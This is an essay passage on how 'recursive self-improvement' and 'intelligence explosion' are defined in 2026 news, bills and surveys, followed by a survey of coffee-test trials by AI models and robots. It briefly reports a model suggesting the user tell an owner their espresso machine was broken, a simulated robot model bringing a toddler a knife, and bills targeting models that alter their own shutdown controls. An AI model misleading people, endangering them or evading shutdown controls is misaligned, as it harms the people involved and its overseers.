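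Other forecasts from the period sounded bolder when people repeated them without their context. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

### News reports in 2026

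The confusion between learning and designing appeared again in January 2026, when Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* gave "recursive self-improvement" as the technical name for models that learn as they go. Demis Hassabis had told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training. The article also mentioned AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

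These are three different things. A model that learns how a customer likes invoices filed has improved after release, but it is no better at AI research. AlphaZero became far better at Go using a learning method that people had written and that did not change. An automated researcher could build a much better successor without ever changing itself. Only this last example comes close to what Anthropic means by RSI. Axios left out the recursive part, which is whether an improvement helps the system make the next one.

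Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) used both a loose and a strict meaning of self-improvement within a few lines. It introduced Good's intelligence explosion, called it "recursive self-improvement", and suggested that this "may already be underway" because AI has helped to design AI for years. It then said that "true self-improving systems" were just around the corner. The first claim uses Karpathy's meaning, and the second uses one closer to Anthropic's. A reader could easily conclude that Good's explosion may have begun, but neither claim implies this.

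Later that month TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) acknowledged that the term is as hard to pin down as AGI. The article's basic definition is an AI system that can continuously upgrade itself. It added that once AI manages the upgrades better than people do, the loop can close, and people are no longer necessary or even helpful. That is Cotra's "supremacy", which requires much more than continuous upgrading. TechCrunch also described the closed loop as limited only by computing power, which ignores that improvements get harder to find and that a training run can take months.

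That summer, Der Spiegel wrote that self-improving algorithms could set their own goals. Most definitions don't require this. A system could design its successor without help while still working towards a goal people gave it.

The Associated Press did better in September with *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an explainer that Fortune published. It reported that some leading AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others require full autonomy. It also quoted two academics who used the term differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was talking about the autonomous kind, and said that trying to build it was probably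 "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Aguirre and Thickstun could both be right. The full headline applied Aguirre's remark to "full autonomy", but the shorter page title dropped those words, which made him seem to condemn RSI in general, including the routine kind that Thickstun described.

The explainer also left out definitions that depend on how growth behaves. Aguirre said that progress gets faster as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. This is a good reason to expect faster research while AI is replacing people. Once AI does all the work, no slower human workers are left to replace, and any further acceleration has to come from the AIs becoming more productive faster than the research gets harder.

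Nine days later, the phrase appeared in an Axios headline. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported on a white paper whose authors included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Near the top, Olson wrote that, according to them, AI that can automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Anyone who stopped reading there would have mistaken a warning about a possibility for a forecast. Further down, he reported that they considered an explosion far from certain, because scarce computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or trouble with automation could each prevent it.

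In one scenario Olson summarizes, a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. If that meant four weeks, progress would be about 13 times as fast as it is now. This would meet Good's 1962 definition of "explosive", faster than any science had ever moved, but it would not have to be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Olson doesn't say how long the faster pace would last, which matters as much as the speed. AI would be about a year ahead of where it would have been at today's pace after one month, and 12 years ahead after a full year.

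### What the bills would forbid

Vague wording has more serious consequences in a criminal law. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

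*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold for superintelligence. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. An AI that only matched human performance across that range would usually be called AGI, and people debating an intelligence explosion would not call it superintelligent. Under this definition it would be illegal, and the self-improvement loop that Good and Chalmers described might never start, because most versions of it begin with an AI at about that level.

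The summary does not mention self-improvement. The full bill mentions it only once, without defining it, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece by Del Schlangen in Reason. The bill instead lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

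Because the bill joins autonomy and acceleration with "or", it would forbid a system that met either threshold. It also applies to what a system can do, so a company would break the law by building a capable AI researcher even if it never used the system.

Schlangen argues that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that leading companies already have. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". He notes that people could dispute whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. A defendant could reply that automating some research tasks is different from automating the whole process. The sponsors may not mind a broad reading, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department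 had written safety rules. But people who could go to prison under the bill need to know in advance which reading applies.

Casar has since asked for a narrower bill. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. He then said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the broader bill, which leaves the term undefined. A skinny bill would need a definition even more, because it would not include the broader bill's list of characteristics.

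Representative Ro Khanna's plan has the same gap, at least in outline. According to a summary described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The second ban is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a model has altered its shutdown controls. Khanna consulted METR, among other organisations, although METR's researchers avoid using RSI as a technical term.

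An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would set up an evaluation programme instead of a ban. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a third-party summary, the programme would assess highly autonomous systems that might modify themselves to get around human control. Such self-modification resembles Yudkowsky's original idea of a program rewriting itself. The bill might not cover an AI that trains a separate successor, the case that worries Anthropic.

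In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills like his, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law.

The British government has focused on control. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports this as the point where AI could improve itself without human direction. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript, in which Burnham reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute defines RSI as AI building more capable AI "without any human involvement", and considers it highly uncertain whether this will happen. Liam Byrne,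 the MP questioning Burnham, had just said that some companies were already beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". The institute had written only that companies use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development.

Burnham proposed that countries agree on one principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But involvement, direction and control are different things. A-Evolve-Training arguably ran without human involvement, but people directed it by setting its objective and limits, and presumably they could have switched it off. Conversely, engineers might be involved in every stage of a project but no longer understand its results well enough to control them.

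A California bill from December 2026 mostly avoids these terms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 calculations. It would cap the share of computing power these developers can devote to such research. After last changing a model, a developer would also have to wait before using it to automate frontier AI research, but could sell it in the meantime.

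The delay directly affects generation time, which Ord considers so important. A three-month delay would limit a company to about four rounds a year of using each new model to help build the next, however clever the models became. The cap limits how much computing power the loop can use. Lifland and his colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so they are not neutral. The bill also has weaknesses. Someone would have to decide what counts as automating research, and a company spending $900 million could run a very effective loop without being covered.

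Oakmere, the hypothetical company whose AI writes most of the code while people choose the research, would face very different treatment under these proposals:

| Proposal | What matters | Does it cover Oakmere? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whether its AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Arguably, because AI already does much of the work |
| Khanna's bill | Whether its models recursively self-improve | Unclear without a definition |
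| Burnham's principle | Whether people keep control | It complies, as far as anyone can tell from these facts |
| California's SB 27 | How much it spends and how large its training runs are | Yes, if it is big enough |

### What surveys asked

Surveys raise a similar problem, because the answers depend on the event in the question. In the 1972 survey, British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have intelligence "at [the] adult human level". The largest group thought this was more than 50 years away. Darrach, by contrast, had reported in *Life* that many experts expected it to take just 15 years, rather than the three to eight he attributed to Minsky. The survey question was about human-level machines, so the results don't show how many respondents expected an explosion afterwards. The respondents also don't seem to have given their level of confidence. Muehlhauser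 knew of no other expert survey on the timing of such machines until 2005.

AI Impacts later surveyed machine learning researchers about the argument for an explosion, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In each survey, roughly half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

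This was a better question than "Do you expect an intelligence explosion?" because it specified a speed and a deadline. It still doesn't measure how many researchers expected an explosion. The argument starts from AI that already does nearly all research, so a researcher could accept it while thinking such AI was a century away. The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept. A tenfold speed-up might then level off, so someone who believes in Ord's third phase, with fast but steady exponential growth, could agree with the argument while rejecting a singularity.

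All three surveys predate the coding agents and research data of 2026, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also can't show whether the word "explosion" itself alarms people. To test this, a pollster would have to describe the same scenario to similar groups under different names and compare their answers.

### Does the wording mislead?

People who defend the dramatic language think it conveys the most important fact, that there might be little time to act. The white paper that Olson describes warns that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". A phrase such as "self-sustaining acceleration" is more precise, but a congressman is unlikely to use it in a post calling for a ban. If progress could speed up tenfold within a few years, a word that makes people prepare early is useful even though it isn't literal.

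The main weakness of this defence is that "explosion", though a good warning about speed, leads people to look for an event that is easy to notice. If Cotra and Mowshowitz are right that people will lose their role in stages, a government waiting for such an event may wait too long. Companies can also truthfully deny that an explosion is happening while their research becomes several times faster.

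Others object that the terms are vague. *When Intelligence Learns to Invent Itself*, a trade press article, complains that writers now describe almost anything repetitive as recursive, including an agent that runs a test and repairs an error. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, similarly thinks AGI stopped being a useful term as early as 2022. Listeners are now likely to imagine totally different things when someone talks about AGI. The original ChatGPT had already made the term awkward because it was clearly general, unlike earlier systems, but well below human level at most things.

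RSI seems to be going the same way. A loose term does little harm while the thing it refers to is far off, because everyone agrees it hasn't arrived. It causes trouble when real systems meet some definitions and not others, as they do now. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in its systems. Willison, who called RSI OpenAI's "new AGI", noticed that one of the company's articles on the subject didn't spell out the acronym.

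The case for measurable terms is very strong for laws and company promises, because an inspector can check how much computing power a company uses for research, how long it waits before using a new model, or whether a model has changed its own shutdown controls. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose report Axios covered in January, recommend better transparency and targeted reporting by AI companies, but warn that badly designed requirements could backfire. Measurable terms can also mislead. For example, the share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of the pace of progress.

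The most cynical view is that the wording sells AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the phrase spread on social media after Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*. Sakana AI, a Japanese research organisation, launched an "RSI Lab". The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large early funding rounds were going to start-ups focused on the trend. Axios had reported in January that one such start-up, from Richard Socher, might be valued at around $4 billion.

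Larger investments also depend on the idea. Efrati, in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, quotes Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, calling RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. Salvaggio notes that METR's report on Anthropic came shortly before the company's stock market listing, in which it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

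These facts show that companies have a motive to make RSI sound close, but not that the claims are false or that the people making them are insincere. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full RSI might make it harder for people to keep control of AI, which is an unusual thing to tell customers, though investors may take it as a sign of power. In that essay, Anthropic also judged the most likely scenario to be one where AI keeps speeding up engineering while people stay in charge of research, which isn't RSI by the essay's own definition.

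The marketing explanation also fits some users of the phrase much better than others. It doesn't explain why Casar wants to ban RSI or why Aguirre calls it a terrible idea. DeepLearning.AI has its own interests, since it teaches people to build AI and argues against a pause. A commercial motive is a good reason to ask a company which definition it is using and what data it has withheld, but only the data can show whether its research is speeding up.

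## The coffee test and how machines have done on it

People can announce AGI or RSI without saying what would count as evidence for it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The coffee test is popular partly because it seems to avoid this problem. A robot has to enter a home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, and anyone can check whether there is coffee in the cup.

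### Wozniak's prediction

Popular lists of AGI tests usually credit the coffee test to Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, but he was predicting that robots would fail. He made the remark in an interview with the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now. Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?*, dated 23 July 2007, quotes the remark at length and calls the interview recent, which fits the 2007 date usually given for it.

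Wozniak thought that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. He expected each robot to be good at a single task, and he predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He had a harder task in mind than the literal wording, which engineers could have met even in 2007 by fixing a robot arm to a bench beside a coffee machine. He described walking to a house, opening the door, going the wrong way, turning back, finding the kitchen and working out what might be a coffee machine. The quoted passages don't contain the word "unfamiliar", but going the wrong way suggests that the house is unfamiliar.

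Wozniak's reason was that a person needs 10 or 20 years of life to learn all this, and that nobody can program it. The blogger replied that visitors find a friend's kitchen in seconds, and that engineers can program a robot with skills a child has to learn, as they programmed the computer Deep Blue to play chess. The evidence so far favors Wozniak, because the robots that now do best in unfamiliar homes learned from huge amounts of data. His further claim that we would never have artificial intelligence at all was much weaker.

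He seems to have changed his mind since. Assembly Magazine reports that he expects humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories, and that he challenged inventors to build one that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

### How the prediction became a test

The rules come from *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the Foresight Institute's account of a weekend meeting at the University of Tennessee. Foresight is an educational organisation best known for its interest in nanotechnology. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, and Itamar Arel organised the meeting to find milestones for the field. The participants looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded program could not, and the account's writer proposed "The Wozniak Test".

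The account has no byline or date, but it places Wozniak's interview "a few years ago", which suggests it was written in 2009 or 2010. The most likely author is J. Storrs Hall, who led Foresight at about that time, but this is an inference.

| Stage | What the robot has to do | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Find the doorbell or knocker, or simply knock | Vision and control of its hand |
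| Introduction | Explain itself to the householder and enter once invited | Understanding and producing speech |
| Search | Find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment | Navigation, recognising objects, and following a gesture towards a cabinet |
| Brewing | Make coffee to the householder's taste | Planning, asking questions, and handling unfamiliar pots and cups |
| Serving | Take the coffee to another room | Carrying a full cup and finding the way |

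The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot may ask questions, and would have to ask how the householder takes their coffee. Nobody may help it physically.

Each stage involves many smaller tasks. The Queensland Brain Institute, which calls the coffee test a well-known benchmark in robotics, mentions picking a spoon out of a drawer, positioning a kettle under the tap and filling it with the right amount of water.

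According to the Foresight account, coordination is the biggest advance a robot would need. Engineers normally give a robot a well-defined problem, but a robot in an unfamiliar house has to discover what the problems are. Coordination is also difficult because errors accumulate. If the test had ten steps, a robot that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete all ten only about 60% of the time, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would complete them about 35% of the time. A robot can therefore look impressive in short videos and still fail most complete attempts, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

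The rules set no time limit, number of homes or pass mark. The nearest thing to a pass mark is the writer's guess that a ten-year-old, after a week of practice in various homes, could make coffee in "the vast majority of homes". By that standard, making one good cup of coffee in one new kitchen would not be enough to pass.

### Two other tests

Participants at the Foresight meeting also discussed the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some participants thought it set the bar too high and tested the wrong thing, because the machine has to fool the judge as well as be intelligent.

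In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test with five-minute conversations. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time; random guessing would have given 50%. A machine had passed a short version of the supposedly excessive test while robots were still struggling with the coffee test, a chore that most ten-year-olds can learn. The Turing test requires no body, and language models had an enormous supply of human writing to learn from.

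Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass it, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it can register partial success. It is far broader than the coffee test, since making coffee in other people's homes is a small part of one job. It is also much harder to run, because it requires listing the jobs and deciding what "acceptably" means for each.

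### A language model with a person for a body

A language model can attempt the thinking part of the coffee test if a person does the physical work. A blogger in London tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, after reading an online comment that robots still couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The blogger sent photographs from a phone, starting in the hallway, and followed Claude's written directions.

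Claude and the blogger reached the living room before the kitchen, though the blogger may have misread one of the directions. In the kitchen, Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue flask for a French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood beside it. A real kettle was on a counter that Claude never asked to see. Claude also got confused about which burner the pan was on, and the blogger eventually gave up and moved the pan. The blogger disliked the resulting black coffee until adding milk and sugar without Claude's help.

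One reader counted three mistakes from which Claude could not have recovered without human help, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the whole job. That works out to one such mistake every 2.3 minutes. If these mistakes occur at random at a steady rate, Claude's chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/2.3). That chance falls to half at about 1.6 minutes, which would be Claude's time horizon for making coffee, and to about 5% at seven minutes. These are very rough estimates from a single trial, and the reader's range for the time horizon was 33 seconds to eight minutes.

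Directing somebody from occasional photographs is difficult for people too, and nobody ran the same trial with a human giving the directions. But the trial also made the task easier, because the blogger interpreted several vague instructions charitably and a person did all the pouring.

Others later tried newer models in their own homes. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a small, tidy flat. In a home with the kitchen next to the entrance, GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one arguable error, not mentioning that the kettle should be opened before turning on the tap. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed badly in another home. One repeatedly directed the user to the wrong button instead of the power button, then suggested telling the owner the espresso machine was broken. The kitchens and helpers differed, so these results can't be used to rank the models, but they show that some models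 can sometimes direct a person through the whole job.

Poor understanding of physical surroundings also appears in more careful experiments. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models by having them control a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe when they only had to describe what they would do, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood where they were or what was around them. In 30 of 100 simulations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so such errors would be rarer in ordinary use, but they still matter for the coffee test because it involves boiling water in somebody's home.

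The best models have less trouble with unfamiliar environments on a screen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI must explore a new environment and work out the goal without written instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

### Robots with coffee, and robots in strange homes

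Robots have been operating coffee machines for some time. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid that had learned to use a Keurig capsule machine from videos of people using one. *Being-0* (2025) describes a humanoid that carried a cup to a coffee machine in a robotics laboratory, using a map that showed the machine's location. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of robot tests, has a coffee task in which the machine and cup are ready and the robot only has to press the button to start and stop the coffee. The difficulty comes from changes in the lighting. For longer chores, such as preparing dinner, the robot receives notes on where the household keeps things, which removes much of the search that the coffee test requires.

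The Edinburgh robot attempted more of the task. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a seven-jointed arm that researchers led by Ruaridh Mon-Williams presented in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The arm took spoken instructions and looked for a mug in drawers with unfamiliar opening mechanisms. It then mixed instant coffee with water from a kettle, and could adapt if somebody moved the mug. But it did not have to arrive at a house, find the kitchen or serve the coffee in another room. The university's announcements don't give the number of attempts or successes.

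Getting robots to work in new places has been the harder problem. When Physical Intelligence introduced its robot-control model *π0.5* (2025), it identified generalisation, rather than agility, as the biggest challenge in robotics. Several groups made real progress on generalisation in 2026.

Figure ran the most informative trial. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training. The robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Robots with the same hardware and task training, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

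*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, describes strict scoring for robots doing household chores. To succeed at tidying a living room, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. There was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. The other two chores were making a bed and folding towels, and none of the three involved coffee. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

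Researchers at Stanford and Caltech came closer to the coffee test, though their robot did not brew any coffee. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a library of ready-made movements. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered bags of coffee in the middle of the island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice. It also fetched medicine that was out of view when the user asked for it.

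Other demonstrations from 2026 involve food and housework. In June, a robot called the SeeLight S1 served bread and reheated fried chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan (Shen and Du, 2026, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). By then, its maker had sent the first 100 robots to households for testing. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Matrix Robotics say their robots can greet visitors and serve them coffee (AFP, 2026, *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*). Serving a drink, however, is much easier than making one in an unfamiliar kitchen. By October, a San Francisco company was offering to clean people's homes with humanoids (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*).

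On 5 December, Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, described a video of a robot cooking a burger and then cleaning up. The video is one continuous take, which the company sped up to as much as four times normal speed. A continuous take rules out hidden cuts, but viewers can't tell how many earlier takes failed.

| Trial | Did it make coffee? | Was the place new to it? | Did people help? | Attempts and successes |
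|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh arm, 2025 | Yes, instant | The drawer mechanisms were | They gave spoken instructions, and a photograph shows someone holding the cup | No count in the university's announcements |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, instant | Yes | A person did all the physical work and rescued it | One attempt, with three serious mistakes |
| SeeLight S1, June 2026 | No, breakfast | Unclear; it was a model apartment | Unclear | One breakfast described |
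| Figure's Helix 2.5, September 2026 | No, three other chores | Yes, 30 homes | Any safety intervention counted as failure | 237 of 420 |
| HomeBody, September 2026 | No, it tidied coffee bags | Yes | People gave the instructions | Two tasks shown |
| Tau Robotics, December 2026 | No, a burger | Unclear | Unclear | One take shown |

### Has any robot passed?

No robot is known to have passed the full coffee test by early December 2026. The Edinburgh arm made coffee, but not in a house. Figure's robots worked in unfamiliar houses on tasks other than making coffee. None of these trials included the whole sequence from the front door to a cup served in another room.

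A robot that makes coffee in only one kitchen does not pass the test, however reliable it is, because its makers can settle nearly everything in advance. They know where the machine stands, how its lid opens and which shelf holds the cups, so the robot can repeat movements that would be useless in another kitchen. According to the Foresight account, if coffee were all anybody wanted, it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot.

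The Foresight writer also expected that programming a robot for every kind of pot and kitchen would be so expensive that the only economical way to pass the test would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That argument is weaker now, because companies can afford a huge amount of practice at one task. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee, so that humanoids can learn from the recordings. A robot trained this way in enough kitchens might pass the coffee test and still be unable to do a similar chore, such as making tea.

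## Whether everyday tests show what matters for self-improvement

An intelligence explosion would need a machine that is good at AI research, and such a machine might still fail the coffee test. Nobody has shown a robot passing the full test, so AI is not yet general if "general" covers everything people do with their hands. But this doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is far away.

### Coffee and AI research

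| | Can do AI research | Cannot do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Can make coffee in a strange kitchen | Most human AI researchers | Most ten-year-olds |
| Cannot make coffee there | A paralysed human researcher, and perhaps a future AI in a data centre | A chess program |

Every box in the table contains an example, so neither ability guarantees the other. Researchers who lose the use of their hands do not become worse at designing algorithms, and an AI in a data centre could be in much the same position. The ten-year-old can do everyday tasks but cannot design algorithms. A robot that passed the coffee test after practising in thousands of kitchens might likewise be no better at designing its successor than before.

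Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only "intellectual activities". These probably include working out which object is the kettle, so Claude's mistake in directing the London blogger to a saucepan counted against its being ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Its lack of hands did not, because pouring water is hardly an intellectual activity. Even the mistake is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because Yudkowsky thought a machine far short of ultraintelligence could start one.

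AI could in principle be able to automate research without being able to pass the coffee test, but the two abilities might still usually go together, for example if one general talent for learning produced both. Failing the test would then be evidence that AI was a long way from automating research. That evidence would be weaker if AI that was close to automating research would also be likely to fail.

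Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is close to automating AI research, and that the chance no robot would have passed the coffee test yet is 90% if AI is close and 99% if it isn't. Learning that no robot has passed should lower their estimate only from 20% to about 18.5%. The failure would be strong evidence only if robots usually learned to make coffee before AI learned to do research, and the history of AI gives good reason to doubt that they do.

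### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for machines, and vice versa. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

Moravec's explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve our ancestors' ability to see and move, so these skills are extremely refined and we use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

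The Queensland Brain Institute describes the same pattern in computers, which calculate superbly but struggle to turn on a tap, fold a towel or find an object and pick it up. It attributes these difficulties to robots' poor understanding of their surroundings rather than to their bodies, since Boston Dynamics' Atlas is agile enough for housework.

A second and probably more useful explanation now is a shortage of data. Language models learned from a vast supply of text, but nobody had recorded people using their hands at anything like that scale. Figure's trial in rented homes supports this, since its robots did far worse without the company's large dataset of human behaviour. The chores included folding towels, so the institute's list is already going out of date.

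The paradox is a tendency with many exceptions, and people probably remember the surprising cases best. It also doesn't imply that AI research must be easy for machines. Writing experimental code has turned out to be fairly easy for them, but choosing a good question seems to be hard for both machines and most people.

### The best case for the coffee test

The Foresight Institute's account proposed the test as a *pons asinorum* ("bridge of asses") for AGI with a body. The phrase was a nickname for an early proof in Euclid that weak students could not get past. The test's main merit is that the robot has to work out for itself what the problems are.

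Finding problems matters in research too. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering but dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests. The coffee test therefore measures an ability similar to one that today's research agents lack. The similarity may be shallow, though, because a robot that reliably notices when the coffee filters have run out could still fail to notice that an experiment lacks a control group.

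The test is also hard to cheat. A robot's makers don't know which house it will enter, so memorised answers, which can inflate scores on written tests, are of little use. Companies can now pay for practice in many kitchens, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The result is public too, because anyone watching can see whether the robot made the coffee, whereas Anthropic could redact much of METR's evidence about its research.

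Finally, the test measures physical skill. Improving algorithms doesn't require physical work, but the slower loops through chip design and chip production eventually do. A robot that can cope with unfamiliar kitchens would probably be more useful on a building site than one that needs everything in its place. It might add much less inside a finished chip factory, where conditions are predictable and machines already carry the silicon wafers. People could also do the physical work for an AI for a while, as the blogger did for Claude.

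### The best case against it

The coffee test covers one chore, and the result is a pass or a fail. A robot that improved from completing none of ten steps to completing nine would still fail, so years of rapid progress might not show up. One more improvement could then produce a pass that looked like a breakthrough. The test is therefore a poor warning system, even for progress in robotics. Trials that count successes over several chores and many homes, like Figure's, are much more informative.

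The problem is worse for self-improvement, because the result of the coffee test has no connection to research. An AI could automate most of a laboratory's work before robots could make coffee, so someone who relied on the test would get no warning. If robots learned to make coffee first, that person would get a false alarm.

### How quickly can it learn?

François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible, proposed a different kind of measure two years later. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified a great deal, his formula is:

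intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new game, and both start with built-in knowledge worth 1 unit. One needs 9 units of practice and the other needs 99. Dividing each program's skill by its total knowledge and practice, 10 units for the first and 100 for the second, makes the first ten times as intelligent on this game. By this standard, a robot that needed practice in thousands of kitchens to pass the coffee test would be much less intelligent than a ten-year-old who needed a week.

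Ord describes Chollet's view as measuring capability per unit of input, where inputs can also include computing power. The definition is attractive in theory but hard to apply, because someone has to decide how to add up data, knowledge and computation.

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test the idea. Each puzzle is new to the system, so practice on old ones should be of limited help. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of games that come without instructions. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra played them in September 2026, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

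The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves but 70.3% with the standard software, which preserves only the notes a model chooses to keep. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the two figures were 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, at 81.2%.

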